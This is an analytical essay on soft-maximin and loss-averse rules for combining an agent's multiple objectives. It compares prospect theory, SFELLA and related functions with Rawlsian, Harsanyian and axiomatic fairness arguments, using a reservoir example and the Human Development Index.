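The prospect theory function ranks T, the plan that lets one objective fall furthest, above the other plan. Multiplying losses by 2.25 with no curvature gives a tie, so the ranking comes from the curvature, not from loss aversion. If the function is convex for losses and passes through zero, a loss of 4 lowers the value at most twice as much as a loss of 2, so concentrating the loss is at least as good as spreading it. If it is concave for losses instead, a loss of 4 lowers the value at least twice as much, so spreading the loss is at least as good as concentrating it.

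The prospect theory function prefers T only mildly. It would switch to S if S's losses were 1.8 on each objective instead of 2. SFELLA prefers S much more strongly, and would still prefer it to a single loss of 4 if S's losses were up to 3.3 on each objective.

Curvature can also protect the lowest objective without loss aversion. If a designer divides SFELLA's values for losses by four and leaves its gains alone, a loss of 1 subtracts 0.43 and a gain of 1 adds 0.69, so gains count for more than losses at that size. The modified function still gives S the higher score, −3.2 versus −13.4.

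Loss aversion helps when one objective is above zero and another is below. In the original reservoir table, Q scores highest under the prospect theory function, as it did when losses were doubled, with 5.3 against 2.8 for P and 1.1 for R. But the function gives an objective less weight the further its score falls below zero, which is when protection matters most. The slope, which acts as the objective's weight, falls from 1.98 at a score of −1 to 1.68 at −4.

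Concavity for losses is therefore what protects the lowest objective when several objectives have losses. Smith and colleagues' rule is concave for losses, but this concavity doesn't come from psychological loss aversion.

At least one decision method adds up prospect theory values over several criteria. Więckowski and Sołtysik's *Simulating decision-makers' behaviour in risk management problems using prospect theory* studies this method, which gives each criterion its own neutral point, applies the value function to the distance from that point, rescales the results and takes a weighted sum. The sum indicates how far an option invites risk-taking, and decision-makers read it alongside a separate score for the option's attractiveness rather than simply choosing the option with the highest sum. If they did choose that way, with criteria on a common scale, the method would favour concentrated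 losses whenever the exponent for losses was below 1.

### What people do with losses

The sum over two objectives has the same form as an even gamble. Plan S corresponds to losing 2 for certain, and plan T to a coin toss between losing 4 and losing nothing. Tversky and Kahneman list risk seeking among the main findings any theory of choice must explain. When people must choose between a sure loss and a substantial chance of a larger one, they often take the gamble. The convex half of Tversky and Kahneman's curve is meant to describe this behaviour, and an agent that copied the behaviour would pick T.

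Not everyone's curve is convex for losses. Abdellaoui and colleagues reviewed studies that measured individual curves while allowing for how people weigh probabilities. Convexity was the most common pattern in these studies, but only 24 to 47 per cent of participants showed it, and linear and concave curves were also common. In older studies without this allowance, about 40 per cent of participants had concave curves. Abdellaoui and colleagues' own experiment found convexity for most people. A designer who wants a concave curve for losses can therefore cite a sizeable minority of people as support, but not the typical participant.

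A dislike of bets is also only indirect evidence about the curve the reservoir operator should use to combine objectives. *What is Loss Aversion?* (Schmidt and Zank, 2005) uses the original 1979 definition, under which people are loss-averse if they dislike even bets to win or lose the same amount, and dislike them more as the stake grows. In the original theory, this is equivalent to a curve that is steeper for losses than for gains. In the 1992 version it is not, because people may also give a 50 per cent chance of losing a different weight from a 50 per cent chance of winning. With the 1992 estimates, the weight on winning is 0.927 times the weight on losing, so a person whose curve was slightly steeper for gains could still refuse every even bet. The operator has no probabilities to weigh, because the effects of each plan are known exactly.

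*An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice* (Chung, Glimcher and Tymula, 2019) tested the question more directly. It first shows that prospect theory, extended to choices without risk, predicts that people who have to give things up will prefer keeping all of one good and none of the other to keeping any mixture. It calls this paradoxical because it would mean that shoppers facing losses avoid mixed baskets.

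They then ran an experiment with two real consumer goods, in which the same participants made choices about both gains and losses, with and without risk. With gambles, the participants behaved as prospect theory predicts, avoiding risk for gains and seeking it for losses. Without risk, they preferred mixtures for both gains and losses. Chung and colleagues also found no relationship between how strongly a person's preferences curved under risk and under certainty.

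This is good evidence that people spread sure losses across goods, as they would under Smith and colleagues' rule. It also undercuts their reason for the rule, because the participants did so despite showing the standard pattern for gambles. Ordinary diminishing returns explain the result better. Someone who gives up part of a stock of two goods still has some of each left, and the last few units of either are worth more than the first few given up. On that explanation, people's choices depend on how much they end up with, regardless of the reference point. The experiment covered only one pair of goods, though, and giving up some of a consumer good is very different from flooding a valley.

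### Is SFELLA loss-averse?

SFELLA has "loss aversion" in its name, but whether it is loss-averse depends on the definition. In *An index of Loss Aversion*, Wakker and Köbberling separate a person's attitude to risk into basic utility (the value of the outcomes themselves), probability weighting and loss aversion. Their index of loss aversion is the slope of the utility function just below the reference point divided by its slope just above. An index of 1 means no loss aversion.

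SFELLA has a slope of 1 on both sides of zero, so its index is 1. The same is true of ELA and LELA, whose curves are also smooth at zero. By this measure, all the asymmetry between gains and losses in these functions comes from curvature. The next table shows the ratio of a loss's weight to the weight of a gain of the same size.

| Function | Size 0.1 | Size 1 | Size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
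| SFELLA | 1.10 | 2.48 | 13.8 |
| ELA | 1.11 | 2.72 | 20.1 |
| LELA | 1.05 | 1.67 | 5.6 |

SFELLA's loss aversion resembles the estimates for people when the gains and losses have a size of about 1. It weights small losses and gains almost equally, and for large changes its loss aversion is far stronger than the 1992 estimates suggest for people.

Other definitions compare losses and gains across the whole curve. The economist William Neilson proposed two in 2002, and *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (Vaidanis and Kountouris, 2026) examines them in detail. Under the weak definition, the curve's average drop per unit of any loss must be at least as large as its average rise per unit of any gain, even if the loss and the gain differ in size. Under the strong definition, the curve must be at least as steep at every loss as it is at every gain.

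| Definition | Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | SFELLA |
|---|---|---|
| A loss counts for more than an equal gain, at every size | yes | yes |
| The slope just below zero is greater than the slope just above | yes, by a factor of 2.25 | no |
| Neilson's weak definition | no | yes |
| Neilson's strong definition | no | yes |

The second entry for prospect theory relies on a convention. Vaidanis and Kountouris point out that both slopes of the 1992 function become infinite at zero, so their ratio is undefined there. The factor of 2.25 is the ratio of the slopes at equal distances from zero, however small.

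The most famous loss-averse function, from 1992, fails Neilson's definitions because it flattens out as losses grow. A loss of 1,000 lowers value by about 982, or less than 1 per unit, while a gain of 1 adds exactly 1. The weak definition is equivalent to refusing every fair bet between a gain and a loss relative to the reference point, even when the two differ greatly in size. Without probability weighting, someone with the 1992 function would accept a bet with 1 chance in 1,001 of losing 1,000 and otherwise a gain of 1, which is the kind of bet a conservative rule should refuse.

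Vaidanis and Kountouris show that a curve that levels off at large losses cannot satisfy either definition when losses have no lower limit. They also correct Neilson's proof that the two definitions are equivalent for S-shaped curves, which are convex for losses and concave for gains, by adding the condition that the slope for losses never falls below the slope just above the reference point.

This criticism applies more strongly to another common function, also from Köbberling and Wakker. Like ELA, it levels off exponentially for gains, but it does the same for losses. With a loss factor of 2.25 and the other parameters at 1, it gives S a score of −3.9 and T a score of −2.2. Once an objective has fallen to −4, letting it fall to −100 would lower the score by only another 0.04. A designer who read that SFELLA used an "exponential" for losses and took this formula from the economics literature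 would build an agent that abandons whichever objective is furthest behind.

SFELLA meets Neilson's definitions of loss aversion, but so does every concave curve, because the slope of such a curve never increases as the score rises. The natural logarithm meets them wherever the reference point is, whether at an income of £10,000 or £100,000. Meeting the definitions therefore doesn't show that a rule gives losses special weight, since the rule may only have diminishing returns.

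### The argument from biological need

The biological step in Smith and colleagues' argument is more promising, since it leads directly to concavity. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put forward a model of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as water and temperature near a target level. The model gives an animal a single drive:

drive = (sum of |target − current level|^n)^(1/m),

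where the sum runs over all the body's needs, and n and m are numbers that set the shape. An action is rewarding to the extent that it lowers the drive.

With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that is 4 units short of water and not hungry has a drive of 16. One unit of water lowers this to 9, a reward of 7. If the animal were only 1 unit short, the same drink would bring a reward of 1. This matches Smith and colleagues' premise that a shortage matters more as it gets worse.

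In the model, spreading shortages can also produce a lower drive. Being 2 units short of both food and water produces a drive of 5.7, compared with 16 for being 4 units short of water alone. As with the two reservoir plans, the result depends on curvature, which is set here by the exponent n. Taking the m-th root doesn't change which state has the lower drive. The animal does better to spread its shortages if n is above 1 and to concentrate them if n is below 1, and it is indifferent if n equals 1.

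The model has no loss aversion because it has no gains beyond the target. Too much water raises the drive just as too little does. By contrast, an agent that applied SFELLA to body temperature would always prefer a higher reading. SEBA is closer to the biology because Smith and colleagues allow its safety objectives to measure distance from a target in either direction.

Many goals have no such target. A reservoir operator can nearly always sell more power, and a household can nearly always use more savings. For these goals, the case for concavity comes from diminishing returns, which economists usually assume for money and most goods. A designer could use a curve with a peak for temperature and one that rises more and more slowly for savings. Both curves are concave, and neither needs a kink at the status quo.

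A stronger argument for the rule is that a body needs all its essentials at once. An animal with plenty of food still dies without water. When every objective is indispensable in this way, the lowest one deserves special attention, and even strict maximin can make sense. It is much less clear that this extends to esteem or self-actualization, as the third step of the argument supposes. People can live for decades with little esteem from others, and it isn't obvious that each further reduction hurts more than the last. Smith and colleagues say only that the extension is plausible.

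Survival can also favour the opposite kind of curve. An animal that will die tonight unless it finds 4 units of food should prefer an even chance of finding 4 to a guaranteed 2, because 2 won't save it. The reservoir might have a similar threshold. If a score of −2 on flood protection means water comes over the wall, and −2 on power means the hospital loses electricity, plan S causes two disasters and plan T only one. Concentrating the loss could then be right, even though T has the lower minimum. A smooth concave curve can't represent a point beyond which things hardly get worse, because its slope never gets shallower as the score falls.

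The biological argument also applies only if the scores measure physical amounts, such as litres of water. Suppose the operator instead asks residents to rate how bad each flood would be. Their answers already reflect that two metres of water in a house is much more than twice as bad as one, so applying a concave function to them counts the same concern twice. With the exponential rules, this can greatly exaggerate losses. Applying SFELLA to a loss of 2 gives −6.4, and applying it again to the result gives about −594.

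### From how people choose to how an agent should choose

Even if people did weigh their objectives as SFELLA does, it wouldn't follow that an agent should. People also forget appointments and misjudge probabilities, and an assistant shouldn't copy those errors. The last step of the argument holds only if loss aversion is part of what people value, rather than a mistake they make in pursuing it.

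One reason to regard loss aversion as a mistake is that it can make choices depend on wording. A standard requirement of rational choice, description invariance, is that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman cite extensive evidence that people violate this requirement when the same options are described as gains instead of losses. In such cases, an agent trying to respect people's preferences has no clear instruction, because the same person wants different things under the two descriptions.

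Loss aversion is also reasonable when the extra weight it puts on losses reflects real consequences. People build their lives around what they have, so a family that loses its house to a flood also loses its neighbours, its routines and perhaps a school place, while a family that receives a second house gains much less. Losing something one expected to keep can also be distressing in itself, and an agent that serves people should take that distress into account.

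This defence supports a different rule from the one Smith and colleagues propose. Under that rule, the agent would find out which losses would disrupt people's lives and include the disruption in the scores. The defence doesn't support applying one curve to every objective regardless of what the objective measures. It also doesn't settle how much extra weight losses should get, especially since people differ greatly in how averse to losses they are.

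Wakker and Köbberling separate basic utility, which concerns how good outcomes are, from extra aversion to losses. An agent could keep the concavity that belongs to basic utility and treat the extra aversion as needing its own justification. Most of what SFELLA does would stay the same, because the function has no kink to remove.

The practical effect of the exact parameters is uncertain. Więckowski and Sołtysik simulated 20,000 decision problems, each with five options and five criteria, and gradually changed the exponents for gains and losses by up to 0.5. When they raised the exponent for gains and lowered the one for losses, the ranking position they tracked changed in 37.1 per cent of runs, the largest share among the four attitudes they compared. Agents that copied different people's attitudes to losses could therefore give noticeably different advice.

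### Where to put zero

Moving zero to a worse baseline switched the choice from Q to P when losses counted double, and it can also reverse the choice between spreading a loss and concentrating it. Suppose that, in the example of plans S and T, the dam is failing and would score −4 on both objectives if nobody acted. Measured from that level, S becomes (2, 2) and T becomes (0, 4), and the prospect theory function gives S 3.7 and T 3.4. The function therefore ranks S above T when the operator measures from what would happen without action, but it ranked T above S when the operator measured from today's conditions, even though each plan leads to the same river and power supply under either baseline.

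SFELLA picks S from either zero because, wherever zero lies, any concave function scores an equal split of a fixed total at least as high as an uneven one. When the totals differ, moving the zero can reverse SFELLA's choice, as it did between Q and P when the baseline moved by more than 33 points. A much smaller move can be enough. Suppose plan U scores 10 on power and −1 on flood protection, while plan V scores 1 on both.

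| Zero | U | V | SFELLA's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's conditions | 0.68 | 1.39 | V |
| A level 3 points lower on both objectives | 3.74 | 3.22 | U |

With the lower zero, U no longer contains a loss, so SFELLA applies no exponential penalty to it. ELA would pick V in both cases because shifting all values by the same amount never changes its ranking. This is useful when it is unclear where zero belongs.

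Smith and colleagues do specify a zero, since they want an agent to compare each action with doing nothing. This works well when doing nothing preserves the status quo. With the failing dam, doing nothing leads to a flood, so the designer has to decide whether the zero is today's water level or the flood that will follow if nobody acts. The zero could also be a legal standard, the residents' expectations, or the level at which a need becomes urgent. The designer can't use psychology to choose between these, because people use different reference points in different situations.

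An agent that resets its zero to each new status quo can also accept, in small steps, a trade it would reject as a whole. Suppose it is offered 0.12 points of power in exchange for 0.1 points of flood protection. Under SFELLA, the loss scores −0.105 and the gain 0.113, so the agent accepts. If it then resets both scores to zero, it will accept the same offer again. After thirty rounds, it has given up 3 points of flood protection for 3.6 points of power. It would have rejected that trade if offered all at once, because the loss would score −19.1 and the gain only 1.5.

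A kink at zero, which SFELLA lacks, would stop this. An agent using the prospect theory function would reject an offer of 0.12 for 0.1, because the gain would have to exceed 0.25. Keeping zero fixed at the starting level would also work. SFELLA would then accept the first offer but reject the second, because flood protection would already be slightly lower and power higher. A designer using SFELLA in a changing environment should therefore either record the starting level and keep measuring from it, or add the kink and accept that the agent will reject many small trades worth making.

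## Arguments from fairness and the problem of comparing unlike objectives

Smith and colleagues also draw on political philosophy, describing Rawls's maximin as a form of loss aversion across people, in which a society accepts a smaller total gain for a more equal outcome. Fairness between people supports a concave curve even for losses, where psychological loss aversion does not. But Rawls's own reasons for maximin have little to do with how people feel about losses, and the case for fairness between people is hard to apply to objectives such as power and flood protection.

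### Rawls's reasons for maximin

Rawls imagines people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know their class, talents or aims. He argues that they would first secure equal basic liberties and then adopt the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they improve the position of the least advantaged.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, compares this choice to maximin as a rule for decisions under uncertainty, which the statistician Abraham Wald had studied earlier. He warns that maximin is not a suitable guide to uncertain choices in general, and names three features of a situation that make it plausible:

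- The person choosing has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
- The person cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

None of these is loss aversion, which requires a reference point. People behind the veil have no current position to lose. The nearest thing to a reference point is an equal division of goods, which Rawls uses as a baseline. He holds that those who end up with more must be able to justify this to those who gained least. This requirement would apply even if nobody minded losses more than they enjoyed gains.

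The argument doesn't depend on a dislike of risk either, because the people behind the veil don't know their own attitudes to it. Rawls later explained that they are cautious because they act as trustees for other people's fundamental interests. The second and third features describe what is at stake. Someone whose freedom is secure may gain little from extra wealth, and no amount of wealth makes up for losing that freedom.

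The reservoir case lacks the second feature, because Plan R guarantees at least 0.5 on both objectives but the operator cares a great deal about having more power than that. When all three features are present, they support securing a satisfactory minimum and then caring much less about gains above it. A thresholded rule does this at least as well as a soft maximin.

In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the fairness principle and the rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and sets out to defend the first without relying on the second. He later added that maximin reasoning strongly supports the equal liberties but gives little support to the difference principle.

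### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was the wrong rule even behind the veil of ignorance. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) describes two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would live several months longer with the drug. Harsanyi argues that under the difference principle the drug should go to B, who is less fortunate, whereas common sense favors A, who would benefit far more.

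Maximin favours B in this example only if B is worse off whichever patient gets the drug. If the scores are the years each patient has left, the lowest score is zero either way, and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A. Suppose instead that the scores are the lengths of whole lives. A is 30 and would live to 70 with the drug, while B is 29 and would live to 29.5. Treating A gives (70, 29) and treating B gives (30, 29.5). Maximin therefore gives priority to B, who gains six months, while A loses the chance of 40 more years.

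Only some soft rules avoid this result. Under both SFELLA and a sum of logarithms, the doctor treats A. Under ELA, the doctor treats B if counting in years and A if counting in decades.

Rawls replied that maximin applies to the basic institutions of a society, not to small-scale decisions such as a doctor's. Harsanyi answered that the same choice arises in health policy, where a country must decide whether to prioritize the patients who would benefit most or the most hopelessly ill. He was right that the number of people involved can't by itself change which principle is correct.

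Rawls has a better defence in *A Theory of Justice*, where he considers whether a billion dollars for the better-off should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He answers that such choices don't arise in real societies, because equal liberties, fair opportunity and a competitive economy rule them out. This is a factual claim about societies, so it doesn't help someone designing a general rule for combining objectives. The operator does face such a choice between Q and R, with 5.5 points of power on one side and 0.1 points of flood protection on the other.

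Harsanyi instead assumes that one has an equal chance of being anyone. In a society of two people, the expected score is then 5 if their scores are (9, 1) and 4 if they are (4, 4), so Harsanyi prefers the first distribution, while maximin ranks the second higher. He argues that following maximin amounts to assuming, without justification, that one is almost certain to be in the worst position.

Harsanyi's approach can still produce a soft maximin. Suppose the scores are amounts of some good, and everyone values an amount x at −exp(−x). The expected value behind his veil is then the average of −exp(−x) over everyone, which ranks societies exactly as MORE and ELA do. But this curvature comes from how people value the good. If the scores already measure people's utility, as Harsanyi assumes, he would average them.

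Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals and that neither has made a technical error in decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's veil represents autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal concern for everyone's utility. Both ideals concern how to treat people, so they offer little guidance on how a single operator should combine objectives, which have no claim to fair treatment themselves. The people living in a valley, however, could object if power generation improved at the expense of their flood protection.

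### What fairness axioms imply

Economists have approached the question more directly, by stating requirements for a fair rule and working out which rules satisfy them. The most important requirements are below, where each pair of numbers gives two people's scores.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto | Raising someone's score without lowering anyone else's is an improvement | (5, 3) beats (5, 2) |
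| Anonymity | Who has which score makes no difference | (5, 2) ties with (2, 5) |
| Separability | People with the same score under both options don't affect the choice | If (5, 5) beats (9, 2) when a third person has 10, it also does when that person has 1 |
| Continuity | A small enough change can't reverse a clear preference | If (1, 100) beats (1, 1), it also beats (1.001, 1.001) or something even closer to (1, 1) |
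| Pigou-Dalton | A transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it leaves the giver no worse off than the receiver | (6, 4) beats (8, 2) |
| Hammond equity | Raising the worse-off person and lowering the better-off one is never a change for the worse, provided their order stays the same | (3, 4) is at least as good as (2, 100) |

With three or more people, the first four axioms allow only rules that apply the same increasing function to every score and add the results. By a theorem of Gérard Debreu, separability and continuity imply that the rule adds functions of the scores, possibly with a different function for each person. Pareto makes each function increasing, and anonymity makes them all the same. *On weighted utilitarianism and an application* notes that this derivation needs no assumption about how the scores compare between people. SFELLA, ELA and LELA all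 have this form.

The rule that adds a small fraction k of the total to the lowest score does not satisfy separability. In the separability example, if the third person has 10, the lowest scores are 5 under (5, 5) and 2 under (9, 2), so the rule selects (5, 5) for any k below 3. If the third person has 1, that is the lowest score under both options, and the rule selects (9, 2) because its total is larger. Inequality between the first two people no longer affects the choice because someone else is doing even worse. This is a drawback when the scores belong to people, but it may be acceptable for a machine whose performance depends on its weakest part.

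The Pigou-Dalton principle adds the requirement that f be strictly concave. For (6, 4) to beat (8, 2), f(6) + f(4) must exceed f(8) + f(2), so f must increase more from 2 to 4 than from 6 to 8. The principle requires the same for every such transfer. The resulting rule is called prioritarian, after the view, associated with the philosopher Derek Parfit, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

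Prioritarianism gives Smith and colleagues a better argument for their curves than loss aversion does. Moving from plan T, with scores of (−4, 0), to plan S, with (−2, −2), is a Pigou-Dalton transfer. Every prioritarian rule therefore ranks S above T, while the prospect theory function ranks T higher. The prioritarian argument also does not use a reference point.

Hammond equity is much more demanding. Under Pigou-Dalton, the worse-off person receives everything the better-off person gives up. Under Hammond equity, the better-off person can lose 96 points so that the worse-off person gains 1. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies Hammond equity, Pareto and anonymity. The two-person case shows why. To compare (3, 4) with (2, 100), consider (2.5, 2.9):

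1. By Hammond equity, (2.5, 2.9) is at least as good as (2, 100).
2. By Pareto, (3, 4) is better than (2.5, 2.9).
3. So (3, 4) is better than (2, 100).

The same steps work whenever one option's lowest score is higher than the other's, however much the other person loses. If the lowest scores are equal, the option with the higher second score is better by the Pareto principle.

Leximin violates continuity. It ranks (1, 100) above (1, 1) but below (1.001, 1.001), and the second ranking would hold even if the extra 0.001 were a millionth. Anyone who wants to give the lowest score priority, but not let it override every gain elsewhere, should therefore accept Pigou-Dalton and reject Hammond equity. The axioms don't determine how concave the curve should be, and a sufficiently concave curve behaves almost like leximin.

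### From people to objectives

Anonymity is compelling for people because nobody should count for more just because of who they are. There is no similar reason to treat objectives alike. Anonymity requires plan P, which scores (9, −2), to be exactly as good as a plan that scores (−2, 9). The two may not be equally good, because a town might cope with slightly less power than today but not with slightly more flooding.

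If the designer drops anonymity, separability and continuity still lead to a sum, with one curve for power and another for flood protection. But the designer then has to choose each curve separately, and the principle of helping the lowest objective no longer follows. That principle assumes that −2 on flood protection is worse than −1 on power, which is true only if the two scales are comparable.

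The Pigou-Dalton principle has a similar difficulty. When one person gives another two litres of water, the loss and the gain are measured in the same unit. But taking two points from power and adding two points to flood protection is a transfer only because the operator has decided that the points are equivalent.

Fairness applies more directly when each objective represents what a group of people wants. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, which studies how to train systems with feedback from people who disagree. Half the population scores three alternatives A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half scores them at 0, 0.5 and 1. All three have the same total, so adding the scores doesn't favor B, the compromise. Multiplying the two groups' scores selects B, as does choosing the alternative with the highest minimum score or applying any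 strictly concave function to each score before adding. Anonymity is reasonable here because the groups are the same size, although someone still has to decide that a score of 1 means as much to one group as to the other.

One common solution is to rescale everyone's scores. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Collective decisions under uncertainty*, set each person's worst feasible outcome to 0 and best to 1. They calculate an option's weighted sum for every set of weights in a chosen collection and keep the lowest result. This is an ordinary weighted sum if the collection contains only one set of weights, and maximin if it contains all of them. For two people whose weights can range from 25 to 75 per cent, the lower score always gets a weight of 75 per cent, which is the fixed-share version of soft maximin.

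For the reservoir, this rescaling gives P (1, 0), Q (0.65, 0.96) and R (0, 1), and Q wins easily. But, as with the other calibrations, adding the plan that wrecks the dam switches the choice to P. Kurata and Nakamura require the ranking to stay the same when a new option changes nobody's best or worst outcome. Their requirement doesn't rule out this switch, because the added plan changes the worst outcome for flood protection.

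### What the numbers must mean

In *Leximin and utilitarian rules*, Gevers and Deschamps (1978) worked out which rules remain when scores are only partly comparable. They assumed that one can compare levels and gains across people, but that the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, must then leave the ranking unchanged.

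D'Aspremont's version also assumes at least three people, Pareto, anonymity, separability and a minimal equity condition, which only rules out always siding with the best-off. The rule must then be either leximin or one that ranks options with larger totals higher, though it may use something else to break ties.

The options (1, 9) and (3, 4) show how a soft rule's choice can change when every score is shifted or rescaled by the same amount. The plain sum always prefers (1, 9), and leximin always prefers (3, 4). A sum of logarithms prefers (3, 4), because 3 × 4 is more than 1 × 9, but if every score rises by 10, it prefers the first option, because 11 × 19 is more than 13 × 14. ELA keeps its preference for (3, 4) under this shift, but switches to (1, 9) if every score is divided by 100.

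More generally, a sum of transformed scores is unaffected by a common shift only if the curve is exponential or straight, and by a common change of units only if the curve is a logarithm, a power or straight. Only a straight line satisfies both conditions, so a soft rule of this kind needs scores with either a meaningful zero or a meaningful unit, as the following table shows. Each row adds to the information in the row above, except that the ELA row replaces the zero with a unit.

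| What the scores show | Changes that must not affect the ranking | What becomes usable |
|---|---|---|
| Better and worse within each objective | Any increasing transformation, separately for each objective | A fixed order of priority |
| Which objective is doing worse | The same increasing transformation for all | Leximin |
| How gains on different objectives compare | Adding the same number to all, or multiplying all by the same positive number | Plain sum |
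| A common zero | Multiplying all by the same positive number | Sums of logarithms or powers |
| A common unit but no common zero | Adding the same number to all | MORE and ELA |
| A common zero and a common unit | None | SFELLA and LELA |

The first row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. If nothing is comparable between objectives, a rule that satisfies Pareto and ranks every possible set of scores has to put the objectives in a fixed order and rank by the first one on which the scores differ. The thresholded rule TLO-A doesn't compare objectives either, and only its threshold keeps it from giving safety complete priority.

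SFELLA and LELA, in the last row, need the most information. d'Aspremont calls requiring both a natural zero and a natural unit extremely demanding. Smith and colleagues' zero has a meaning, but the unit of 1 in SFELLA's formula does not.

This result depends on separability. Kevin Roberts showed, as d'Aspremont reports, that a mixture of the average score and the lowest score ranks options the same way when all scores are shifted by the same amount or converted to a new unit. This mixture is equivalent to adding a fraction of the total to the minimum, which Wierzbicki and colleagues recommended. A designer can therefore use a soft rule even when the scores have no meaningful zero or unit, but unaffected objectives can then influence the choice. All the objectives must still share one scale.

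### Logarithms and separate units

A sum of logarithms doesn't require objectives to share a scale, as long as every objective has a true zero and every score is above it. Suppose the operator measures flood protection in units ten times smaller, which multiplies every flood score by 10. Since ln(10x) equals ln(10) + ln(x), every plan's total rises by ln(10) and the ranking stays the same, as it would if the operator changed the unit for power.

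SFELLA lacks this independence, as the reservoir plans showed, because it uses ln(x + 1) for gains, and ln(10x + 1) doesn't differ from ln(x + 1) by a fixed amount. Adding ln(x + 1) and ln(y + 1) ranks options in the same way as multiplying x + 1 by y + 1, which gives

xy + x + y + 1.

This is the product of the two scores plus their sum, and the constant makes no difference. Changing the units of each score separately can change how the sum ranks options, but not how the product ranks them.

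| Option | Product | SFELLA's xy + x + y | Product, flood score × 10 | SFELLA, flood score × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 power, 1 flood protection | 8 | 17 | 80 | 98 |
| 3 power, 3 flood protection | 9 | 15 | 90 | 123 |

SFELLA picks the first option in the original units and the second in the new ones. The product picks the second option in both.

An ordinary logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero and is undefined for zero or negative scores, so it can't handle losses from the status quo. SFELLA avoids this by adding 1 to the score before taking the logarithm, which moves the logarithm's starting point from zero to −1, but it loses the independence from units that makes logarithms attractive.

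### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced these problems with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. It takes the logarithm of income, then converts each measure into an index between 0 and 1 using a fixed minimum and maximum. Until 2010 the Programme combined the three indices by taking their arithmetic mean. It then switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, which ranks countries in the same order as the sum of the indices' logarithms.

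The official reason was that a high score in one dimension should no longer fully make up for a low score in another. Poor performance in any dimension would now directly lower the result, and a given percentage fall in any of the three indices would lower it equally. The Programme wanted the index to reward balanced development, which is close to the reasoning behind soft maximin.

Zimbabwe's figures for 2010 show how much the change mattered:

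| Dimension | Zimbabwe in 2010 | Minimum and maximum | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 47.0 years | 20 and 83.2 years | 0.427 |
| Education | 7.2 years on average, 9.2 expected for children | a combined scale | 0.519 |
| Income per person | $176 | $163 and $108,211 | 0.012 |

The ordinary average of these indices is 0.32, and the geometric mean is about 0.14. The geometric mean is lower because income is barely above the minimum.

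The economist Martin Ravallion objected to the trade-offs this implied. He calculated that in Zimbabwe the new index valued an extra year of life expectancy at 51 cents of annual income per person. Using the table's figures, losing a year of life expectancy lowers the first index by one part in 27, and raising income from $176 to about $176.50 restores the product. A country with a collapsing health system could therefore improve its score with a little economic growth.

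With an ordinary average of the same indices, offsetting that year would take about $19. In Norway, where income was $58,810 and life expectancy was 81 years, it would take about $6,400 with the ordinary average and $6,100 with the geometric mean. Switching to the geometric mean therefore greatly reduced the value placed on longevity in a very poor country but hardly changed it in a rich one.

This follows from giving priority to the lowest score. Zimbabwe's income index is so low that it gets 36 times the weight of life expectancy. Whether that is right depends on whether an income index of 0.012 really describes a worse state than a life expectancy index of 0.427. The income index's minimum of $163 was the lowest income on record, which was Zimbabwe's in 2008. With a minimum of $100, the geometric mean would be 0.26 and a year of life expectancy would be worth almost $4. The maximums matter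 much less, since changing one multiplies every country's index by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the new index, replied in 2011 that it measures people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. They said its exchange rates describe how much each dimension contributes to capabilities and shouldn't be read as the value of a human life. This is a fair point about interpretation, and very poor people do gain a lot from extra income. But a ranking of countries still depends on those exchange rates, and it is hard to believe that an extra 50 cents a year adds as much to capabilities as a year of life.

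Ravallion preferred to raise each index to a power between 0 and 1 before adding, as Satya Chakravarty had proposed, rather than return to the ordinary average. With a square root, Zimbabwe's income would get 6 times the weight of life expectancy instead of 36. Chakravarty's method is also a sum of concave transforms, so both methods favour the lowest score, and Ravallion's dispute with the Programme was about how strongly to favour it.

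### The price of fairness

Fair rules can also greatly reduce the total. In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis defined the price of fairness as the share of the highest possible total that a fair rule gives up. They calculated the largest this share can be for maximin and for proportional fairness, which maximizes the product of the scores. These results apply when scores are never negative, everyone has the same highest attainable score, and any mixture of two options is also available.

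| Number of people or objectives | Largest loss, product rule | Largest loss, maximin |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 − (2√n − 1)/n | 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² |
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 9 | 44% | 64% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Suppose a town has $10 million to spend on nine objectives, each scored from 0 to 1 in proportion to spending. Five of them cost $2 million each to complete, and the other four cost $10 million each. To maximize the plain sum, the town completes the five cheap ones, for a total of 5. Under maximin, it brings all nine to 0.2, for a total of 1.8, a loss of 64 per cent compared with the plain sum. Under the product rule, it spends the same amount on each, bringing the cheap ones to 0.56 and the expensive ones to 0.11, for a total of 3.2 and a loss of 36 per cent.

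The limits don't cover a choice between a few fixed plans. In the original reservoir table, P has the highest total, 7. Maximin chooses R, whose total is 86 per cent lower even though there are only two objectives, while Q's is 9 per cent lower. These percentages assume that it makes sense to add points of power to points of flood protection, so the loss from choosing fairly between unlike objectives is only as meaningful as their common scale.

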